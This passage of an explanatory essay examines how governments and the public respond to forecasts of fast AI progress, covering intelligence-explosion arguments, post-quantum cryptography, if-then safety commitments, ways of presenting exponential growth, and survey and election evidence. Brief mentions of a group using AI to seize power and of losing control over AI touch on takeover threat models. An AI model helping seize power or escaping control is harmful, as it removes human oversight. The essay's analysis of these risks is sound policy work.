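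Governments may also prepare late because politicians know too little about technology. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Rusbridger recalls a US senator asking how Facebook made money if it was free. He also reports ChatGPT's estimate that just one of Britain's 650 members of parliament has the expertise to question AI companies properly. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, and expertise may matter less than he thinks, since British ministers had excellent scientists advising them in March 2020 and still acted late on Covid.

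By mid-2026 governments were issuing their own warnings. An intelligence body of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of AI-powered cyberattacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### The case for preparing before an intelligence explosion

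Governments will have even less time to react if AI begins to speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on the number of human researchers. The cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort. AI still adds little to the total, but once it rivals human research, the total will grow at roughly AI's pace.

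Political decision-making would not speed up to match AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if the White House had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

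MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments should prepare for some problems in advance, rather than concentrate on making advanced AI safe and then ask it to solve everything else. They accept waiting for problems they expect to come late, such as advanced nanotechnology. But a small group might use AI to seize power before any system exists that could help to stop them. Institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and AI may not shorten that much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever country gets ahead will no longer have that reason to share.

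The calculation for the programmer's retraining course also applies to laws. If a law takes two years to pass and has to be in force when AI reaches the same 160-hour horizon, legislators have to start six doublings earlier, when the horizon is 2.5 hours. GPT-5 was close to that level in August 2025.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at better than even, and see a real possibility that it will start in the next decade. They don't claim to be sure, and warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that waits for certainty will be too late to prepare. They add that governments would lose little from much of the preparation if the explosion never came. That is true of some of their proposals, such as training civil servants to use AI, but less so of slowing AI development, which could mean giving up medical advances. Preparing early can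 also mean preparing for the wrong thing, as Britain did when it planned for influenza, and having a plan can then make people less alert.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case also depends on research being limited mainly by thinking. If it is limited more by experiments, factories and regulators, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption suggests, governments would have more time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, including drug development.

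### What governments had put in place

The European Union has the broadest AI law, the AI Act of 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The United States has no comparable federal law, and President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Several states have acted instead, including California, which passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Britain set up an institute in 2023 that tests advanced models.

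These measures deal mainly with what developers build and disclose. They might help a government learn sooner that a dangerous capability has arrived, but none of them would support people through mass layoffs.

### A demonstration in cryptography

The US government already had a plan for the threat quantum computers pose to encryption when it received evidence that the threat was closer than it had thought. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built one large enough, but the government began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such a machine, in 2024.

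It had a good reason to start early. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple rule. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and an attack becomes possible in z years, the owner is already too late when

x + y > z.

A ministry that needs its data to stay secret for ten years and takes four years to change its systems has to begin changing them more than fourteen years before the attack is possible.

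In June 2026 an executive order brought the federal deadline for the switch forward from 2035 to 2030. The next month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 1 October the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which sets the rules for the most sensitive US networks, announced measures to support the switch. It confirmed that new commercial equipment for those networks must support the new algorithms from 2027, and gave quantum computers as the only reason.

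Two months later, AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, citing both the companies' discoveries and quantum computing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials said at the same time that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

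The dates only partly support the conclusion that governments ignore forecasts and respond to demonstrations. The largest change, which brought the deadline forward by five years, came in June, before the AI companies' disclosures and before anyone had a quantum computer that could do the damage. The December announcement used more urgent language but set no new deadline. It is too early to know whether operators will move faster.

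The NSA could respond quickly because most of the work was already done. The standards existed, the agency had authority over the networks, and no vote was needed. A government that received equally concrete evidence of coming mass unemployment would have no finished plan to accelerate. The case supports early planning at least as much as it supports waiting for a striking demonstration.

Moving fast also carried the risk of adopting standards that might later prove weak. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate result that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The NSA allows for this risk by advising operators to buy systems whose algorithms they can replace again later. That kind of preparation is useful even if the forecasters have the wrong threat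 in mind.

### Rules that act on a measured trigger

A government or company can also make an if-then commitment, deciding in advance what it will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until safeguards reliably prevent this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, argued for it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, and several leading AI companies had adopted versions by then.

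The main advantage of committing in advance to act once a condition is met is that people with different forecasts can agree to it. Someone who expects AI to stall thinks the condition will never be met, so she expects to give up almost nothing by agreeing. Someone who expects rapid progress gets protection when she thinks it will be needed. Neither has to feel alarmed when the condition is met, because they have already decided what to do. A fixed threshold also helps when each advance in AI is too small to cause alarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on a threshold for when an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine learning researchers.

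When growth is exponential, the threshold for acting has to be much lower than seems necessary. On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published a model of a policy that would impose restrictions whenever weekly intensive-care admissions for COVID-19 passed a threshold, such as 100, and lift them when admissions fell far enough. Patients typically reach intensive care about two weeks after infection. If infections double every three and a half days, they will have risen sixteenfold between the time these patients were infected and the time their admissions trigger restrictions.

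The measurement can go out of date too. Under the EU's AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about a twenty-seventh of that in 2027, far below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the trigger was meant to work without someone having to notice a problem and act.

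A promise is hardest to keep when it requires a large sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

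That argument has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. Since then, it had come to have more to lose by stopping, because its models were far more capable and the company was far larger. The same problem can be expected with any if-then commitment, because the condition is met only when AI has become powerful, which is also when a company loses the most by pausing, and a company can change a rule it wrote itself.

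Companies have kept promises that demanded less of them. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first limited the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Both companies could still release their models. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a trigger can work when the required response lets the company keep operating.

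A law removes part of Anthropic's objection because it also binds competitors in the same country, though binding rivals abroad would still require an international agreement. American unemployment insurance already works partly this way, with extra weeks of benefits beginning automatically in a state when its unemployment measures pass set levels. Congress has still had to add emergency programmes in severe recessions, but officials don't have to persuade anyone to start the automatic benefits. Stopping them requires changing the law, so the slow legislative process that usually delays preparation makes it harder to undo.

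## Numbers and charts that make exponential growth easier to read

Anyone who sets a threshold for action has to judge how soon growth will reach it, and that judgment depends heavily on how the growth is presented. In one experiment, showing people a doubling time instead of the equivalent daily growth rate raised the typical estimate seventeenfold. Much of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers in several countries tested numbers and charts on people who had good reason to care about them.

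### Doubling times and days gained

In late March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave an epidemic scenario to 459 Swiss students, none of whom studied mathematics, physics or similar subjects. A country has 974 cases of a disease, and the number grows by 26% a day. Handwashing and social distancing would slow the growth to 9%. After 30 days, the country would have about a million cases without these measures and 13,000 with them.

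Half of the students read the growth rates, and half read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Within each half, some estimated numbers of cases, while others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million. All answered by intuition, without calculators. The table gives the median answer and the share of students whose answer was too low.

| Question | Correct answer | Given growth rates | Given doubling times |
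|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days of fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days of slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | about 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Doubling times improved estimates of case numbers but helped less with estimates of how much slowing the growth would achieve, which is the question a government faces. The difference between 94% and 87% could be due to chance, and even the better median was a twelfth of the correct number.

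Misjudging the two growth curves explains only part of this error. Schonger and Sele compared each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between that student's estimates of cases with and without the measures. Among students asked about cases avoided first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave a number below that difference. *Intuition and exponential growth* analyzes the data further and shows that students came much closer to the difference if they had already made the other two estimates. So it probably helps to state both outcomes before asking people what the difference is worth.

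Asking for days gained worked better still. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T days reaches N after

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

days. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, or 30 days at the fast rate and 80 at the slow one, so the measures gain 50 days. The time is proportional to the doubling time, which means that linear thinking gives the right answer.

The result slightly overstates the students' skill, because ten doublings are easy to calculate and a correct median doesn't mean that most people were close. A small error in days also means a large error in cases. When cases double every three days, an estimate that is off by six days is off by a factor of four in the number of cases.

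### Knowing about the bias

Schonger and Sele also asked the students how they thought others had answered the question about fast growth. Among those who estimated cases, 83% of the students given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most others had answered too low. Since 90% of the growth-rate group had answered too low, at least 73% of that group must have made the same error they attributed to most others.

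*Intuition and exponential growth* compares misjudging exponential growth to seeing an optical illusion, which persists even after people know it is one. The paper recommends calculating instead of trusting intuition, for example with the rule of 72, in which dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. Something that grows 9% a day doubles in about eight days.

### From better estimates to support for action

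Better estimates may also change what people support. Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested this on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in March 2020. In one study, some participants read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates of recent cases followed the true curve more closely than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019).

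In another study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. One group first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart. This group's final estimates were on average 2.7 times the control group's. The group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024), and a statistical analysis linked this greater support to the higher estimates. The article doesn't give the size of either increase in support, so both may have been small.

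In a German replication, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) analysed the answers of 124 political science students, most in their first semester, in November 2020. The students read that the United States had 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, then estimated the number on 9 April. Those who received a hint to keep doubling every three days, with space to write down the intermediate values, gave estimates 142% higher on average and rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale.

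The hint had no clear effect on support for closing restaurants, wearing masks or teaching partly online. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that the link between fewer contacts and slower spread is the easiest to see, and that most people already accepted masks. But one significant result out of four, in a sample this small, could also be due to chance. They also found that perhaps 10% to 15% of the participants in the American data had answered carelessly, often with huge numbers, which may have distorted the results.

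If the effect is real, it is discouraging for AI. People knew what to do about rising infections, yet better arithmetic clearly raised support for only one measure in four, and the programmer has no equally obvious step to take.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the side represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on a linear chart. The distance from 10 to 100 is therefore the same as from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

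Logarithmic charts show exponential growth as a straight line, which people extend well, so they should improve predictions. The 122 volunteers in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* saw 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. At the slowest growth rate, averaging 31% a day, their estimates from logarithmic charts were about right, while those from linear charts were too low. At the three fastest rates, logarithmic charts had a clear advantage only over linear charts whose vertical axis ran to 10,000 cases, far above the data shown. That range made early growth look flat on linear charts but didn't affect predictions from logarithmic charts.

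Growth in these epidemics slowed over time, so extending a straight line through the latest points on a logarithmic chart would have given too high a forecast. Some of the accuracy may therefore have come from two errors cancelling out.

Logarithmic charts can make it easier to compare how quantities grow, but they make individual values much harder to read. *Is my visualization better than yours?* tested 95 Lithuanian students on charts of imaginary COVID-19 cases in three countries. Only 42% correctly read a value halfway between the 100 and 1,000 marks on a logarithmic chart, which is about 300, and many answered 500. On a linear chart, 86% read the same value correctly. But when asked which of two other countries the Czech Republic's cases would come to resemble, 96% answered correctly from the logarithmic chart and 60% from the linear one. The students' numerical predictions were too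 low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one.

Computer science students did no better than language students at first. After a two-slide lesson, the share who read the logarithmic value correctly rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice, since there was no control group that skipped the lesson.

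A larger American study confirms that many people misread logarithmic charts. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 people US COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic chart and asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Their results imply that about 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. For an invented infection, which nobody could already know about, the figures were roughly 92% and 10%. The linear group also made better predictions for the following week. Linear charts did not have this advantage among the students in Lithuania and the volunteers in the earlier experiment, who had received an introduction to logarithmic scales.

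It is less clear whether the scale changes which policies people support. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear chart worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place. Yet when they compared the two groups directly, none of the four policy answers differed significantly, and the difference in worry was borderline. The policy effects appeared only after they adjusted for other factors, including how well people had understood the chart. Because the scale affects understanding, adjusting for understanding can create differences as well as remove them.

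Two other experiments produced conflicting results. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found that logarithmic charts made COVID-19 seem less dangerous and reduced support for policies against it. Education weakened these effects but did not remove them. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,500 Canadians who saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The groups showed essentially no difference in how much they supported staying at home or when they expected to return to work. However, 54% already gave confinement the highest possible score, and many had probably seen both kinds of chart in the news. Few people have such settled opinions about AI policy, so a chart might have more influence there.

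### Yes-or-no displays

A chart can also show a yes-or-no outcome instead of a changing quantity. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 Americans about an imaginary town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some participants saw 80 years of average winter temperatures, while others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend over time equally strong in both sets of data.

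People who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. They even perceived a larger change in temperature than the people who saw the temperatures. The result held in a repeat of the experiment and with records from five real lakes.

The display probably worked partly by creating a false impression. In a follow-up experiment, the trend was gradual in both the lake data and the temperature data, but 73% of people who saw the lake data said they saw a sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a sudden change also rated the effect of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues warn that such charts can mislead, and recommend showing the continuous data alongside them. They measured what people thought right after seeing a chart,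 so the experiments don't show whether the impression lasts or leads to action.

A display can make change more striking while making people's beliefs about it less accurate. Climate stripes are rows of coloured bars, one per year, that turn from blue to red as the planet warms. *Know Your Stripes?* reports that people already greatly overestimated past and future warming, and that those seeing the stripes for the first time gave even higher estimates.

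### One AI trend in seven formats

These formats can all show the same forecast. Suppose the best AI system had a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal relays. No published experiment appears to have compared these formats using AI forecasts, so the last two columns are inferences from the studies of disease and climate.

| Format | The trend in this format | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
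|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 21% a month | Growth over the next month | Tenfold growth in a year |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | That growth compounds | The horizon on a given date |
| Step by step | 80 hours in March 2027, 160 in June, 320 in October | The size of later gains | That each step assumes the same pace |
| Time to a threshold | A work month in 7 months, a work year in 20 | The time left to prepare | What happens after the threshold |
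| Linear chart | Almost flat until 2025, then very steep | Recent gains in hours | Nearly all earlier progress |
| Logarithmic chart | A nearly straight line since 2019, steeper in recent years | Changes in the pace | The size of recent gains in hours |
| Yes or no | Day-long tasks: no until February 2026, then yes | When AI passed a milestone | Gradual progress on either side |

On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall, with GPT-6 Astra at the top, GPT-5 would be about one centimetre from the bottom and GPT-2 a few thousandths of a millimetre. A reader could easily conclude that nothing happened before 2025. On a logarithmic chart of the same height that starts at GPT-2, GPT-5 would be 15 centimetres up, and the climb to GPT-6 Astra would look like a continuation of the earlier trend, though it added almost 38 hours.

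A logarithmic chart also makes uncertainty look smaller. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, would run far off the top of the linear chart but cover less than five centimetres of the logarithmic one. The straightness of the line also needs some caution, because *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method of calculating time horizons almost guarantees that a model which solves one more task than the last will continue the line.

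The time to a threshold is probably the most useful format for the programmer, because she can compare it with the length of a retraining course. It also shows how much extra time a slowdown would give her. If the doubling time returned to seven months, AI would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work year, in about 40 months instead of 20. The same slowdown would leave the horizon at about 300 hours after 20 months instead of 2,000, but that comparison is harder to turn into a plan.

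A yes-or-no answer about whether AI can do tasks of a given length depends heavily on the length chosen. For tasks that take a person an hour, the answer changed from no to yes in spring 2025, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 50 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts at about 110 minutes. For day-long tasks, it changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each change looks sudden, but the horizon was growing throughout. The required success rate matters just as much. In April 2026, the answer for day-long tasks was yes at 50% success but no at 80%, where the horizon was only three hours. A newspaper that printed only the "yes" would probably leave many readers thinking that AI could reliably do a day's work.

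### Clear displays of doubtful forecasts

These formats work equally well for a forecast that proves wrong. In the German experiment, five doublings from 50,000 gave 1.6 million infections by 9 April 2020, and the hint moved students towards that number. By that date, the United States had confirmed about 460,000 cases. Growth had slowed, so a student who followed the hint perfectly would have overestimated the confirmed count by a factor of more than three. In the American version, people with higher estimates tended to support stricter measures, which suggests that an exaggerated forecast could increase support in the same way as an accurate one.

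The danger is greater with AI because it is easier to draw the trend than to justify it. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can continue past the last measurement with nothing to mark where the evidence ends. The line also looks the same whether or not the measurements apply to ordinary work, where Naam finds much shorter horizons.

A display would be less misleading if it marked where the measurements stop and showed more than one possible pace. For example, it could show AI reaching month-long tasks on METR's tests in June 2027 if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, in January 2028 if the doubling time returns to seven months, and possibly never if progress stalls. A range is less striking than a single line, and some readers may take it as a reason to wait. But it lets the programmer see that her decision depends on the doubling time, which she can check again when the next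 models come out.

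## Telling the public that large changes are near

Most people hear about AI in a sentence or two, often with a date attached. It seems natural that a nearer date would affect them more, and this idea fits construal level theory. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested it in the UC Merced experiment mentioned earlier.

### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year this "transformative AI" would arrive. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated their worry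 about losing work. They also rated several policies, including limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), from UC Merced, says in its abstract that shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for the policies. UC Merced reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, so a forecast 36 years away seemed to worry people more than one two years away.

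That last result is weaker than it sounds. One text's effect can be statistically significant while another's narrowly isn't, even if the two effects are nearly the same size. And if none of the texts had worked, the chance of at least one significant result in three comparisons would still have been as high as 14%. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and comparing two such groups will often not detect a difference smaller than about 0.16 standard deviations. So the experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from naming a near date, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

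### Why the near dates had so little effect

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. If so, the experiment says little about what people would support if they did expect AI soon, because a text has to change a belief before the belief can change anything else:

effect on policy support = change in belief × effect of that belief on support.

Respondents barely changed their minds about when job losses would occur. With the first factor close to zero, the product would be too, however large the second factor was. The respondents' doubt was reasonable, since teachers and nurses still had their jobs in late 2026.

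People may also have been about as worried as they were going to be. By March 2024 they had seen more than a year of headlines about ChatGPT, so even the control group had probably heard similar forecasts. But the pooled texts did raise concern, so people could still become more worried. Many American workers still seem to have room for more concern. In figures from Hartley and colleagues, 53% of those who don't use AI in their jobs put their chance of losing those jobs to it within two years below 5%, as did 40% of those who do.

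A third explanation is that people worried but didn't see what basic income or retraining had to do with them. The best evidence on this comes from *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023). Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then told some of these workers the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. Workers who learned that this figure was higher than their own estimate came to favour higher taxes, a larger basic income and more public money for retraining. Among those whose estimate was at least 50 percentage points below the figure, the preferred tax rate rose by 4 points and the preferred basic income more than doubled. Few workers can have been that far below it, since the average estimate ranged only from under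 25% to nearly 50% across broad occupations.

So people do connect job losses with policy when their own jobs are at risk. Golin and Rauh cite a study by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed how people saw the overall risk, but not how they saw the risk to their own occupation or which policies they preferred. Menon and Zhang's text was more like Ladreit's. It mentioned the programmer's profession but not those of many other readers.

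Workers who received bad news in Golin and Rauh's study became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more willing to retrain or change occupation. This suggests that even a personal warning leads people to seek protection from others before preparing on their own.

The texts may have been too short, although short messages have changed opinions in other studies, at least on the day. Golin and Rauh used little more than a number, and Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, reduced concern about automation in the United States and Germany by giving people scientific information about its likely effects. A message repeated for months might do more, but Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey couldn't track changes over time.

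An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time and measuring people's beliefs before and after.

| Explanation | What to vary or measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People don't believe near dates | How much evidence the text gives for the date | Better evidence changes both the date people expect and the policies they support |
| People are already worried | Each person's worry beforehand | Only people who were calm at first become more worried |
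| The policies seem irrelevant | Whether the text describes everyone's risk or the reader's own | Worry rises equally, but policy support rises only when the risk is personal |
| One text is too little | One text, or one a week for two months | Only the repeated texts have an effect |

Such an experiment would need thousands of people. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a registered plan for a survey experiment, specifies 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. Experiments with groups that small will often miss effects below a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effects of Menon and Zhang's texts were probably smaller than that.

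### What the public already expects

A forecast that large changes are near is new information only to people who expect them later, and survey results differ on how many people do. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked a representative sample of Americans when developers would create several kinds of AI. The median answers were two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for superintelligence. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus predicted general AI in 2032.

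Swedes appear to expect far less. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey from the summer and autumn of 2024, which 1,026 of the 4,046 people invited completed. Only 28% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and about 13% expected this within ten years. But 41% expected a very large increase in unemployment.

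The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

| Survey | Question | Typical answer |
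|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | When will artificial general intelligence exist? | In two years |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | When will superintelligence exist? | In five years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Will AI be able to do all types of jobs as well as humans? | No (72%) |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Will AI cause a very large rise in unemployment? | No (59%) |
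| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | When will AI do eight-hour software tasks reliably? | 2037 |

Americans and Swedes may really differ, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. The Sentience Institute didn't define its terms, so a respondent could take "artificial general intelligence" to mean a slightly better ChatGPT. The Swedish question required machines to do every type of job, which includes repairing roofs and caring for toddlers. The same change in wording affects experts' answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the AI researchers who gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047 gave even odds of full automation of every occupation only by 2116.

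Some answers are hard to reconcile. In the Swedish survey, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%). In the American survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but when people were asked about opposing such regulation, 37% opposed it. Those shares total 108%, so some people probably agreed with whichever version of the question they got.

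Someone who says that general AI is two years away may therefore barely hold that belief. What people mention unprompted is a better guide to their gut-level beliefs. In a Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, the largest group, 27%, named the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 17% named loss of control over AI, and 9%, or about 5% of all adults, named job loss. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025) reports that when household heads were asked directly about AI and their finances, about 21% expected it to leave them worse off within one to five years.

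### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Pew found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

How much voters appeared to care about AI depended on how pollsters asked. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said data centres had been a major factor in their vote. These results are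 compatible because a voter who can name only one issue will probably name the cost of living, but can still say yes when asked about data centres. *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy.

Local votes were much less ambiguous. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Alex Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures on data centres in ten states. The side that wanted to restrict them won 46, with a median share of about 77%. Mills gives a narrower count of 40 wins in 41. People in towns that vote on data centres have often already organised against one, but CBS News also found big national majorities against having one nearby.

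AI's effect on who won is less clear. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But voters were unhappy with Republicans about nearly everything, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats had little to gain by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them.

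### Local harms and general forecasts

Voters seem to have reacted more strongly to their electricity bills than to forecasts of advanced AI. Reason describes higher electricity prices as voters' main worry about data centres, and Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centres were "the part of it voters could see".

But many of these voters hadn't yet felt any harm. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. About 80% of voters overturned the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. They were also acting on a forecast, but it was about their own town, and they could vote on the rezoning, whereas they couldn't vote on whether AI would replace programmers. Protection motivation theory would predict that people act when a threat is local and they can do something about it.

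Forecasts about AI in general may also have influenced how people saw data centres. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that such warnings from executives reinforced people's fears and that broader anxiety about AI affected their view of data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI would then take over. He thought voters felt that the world was "spinning faster", and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

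To help separate the two causes, researchers could describe a proposed building that would use a certain amount of electricity and water, and tell some people that it was a data centre for AI and others that it was a factory. Any extra opposition to the data centre would reflect feelings about AI, or about technology companies. The ballot results are only a hint, because the measures differed in too many ways besides their wording to settle the question. Support for restrictions averaged 76% where the measure used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't. The only restriction to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted on a rule about large industrial projects in general.

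Whatever their reasons, these voters don't help a programmer who loses her job by blocking a data centre, since the company can build it elsewhere. Mamo said policymakers didn't yet have a robust set of answers to workers' fears. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but doubted that officials could tell which layoffs AI had caused.

### Open letters and essays

Open letters have drawn a clearer response from leaders than from the public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that gave the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the warning. Fisher and Severini (2025) describe this episode in *Making AI Inevitable* and object that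 Guterres treated the statement as the agreed view of experts, who disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society at all.

A letter organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed it. The signature count measures how many people saw the letter and already agreed with it, so it can't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

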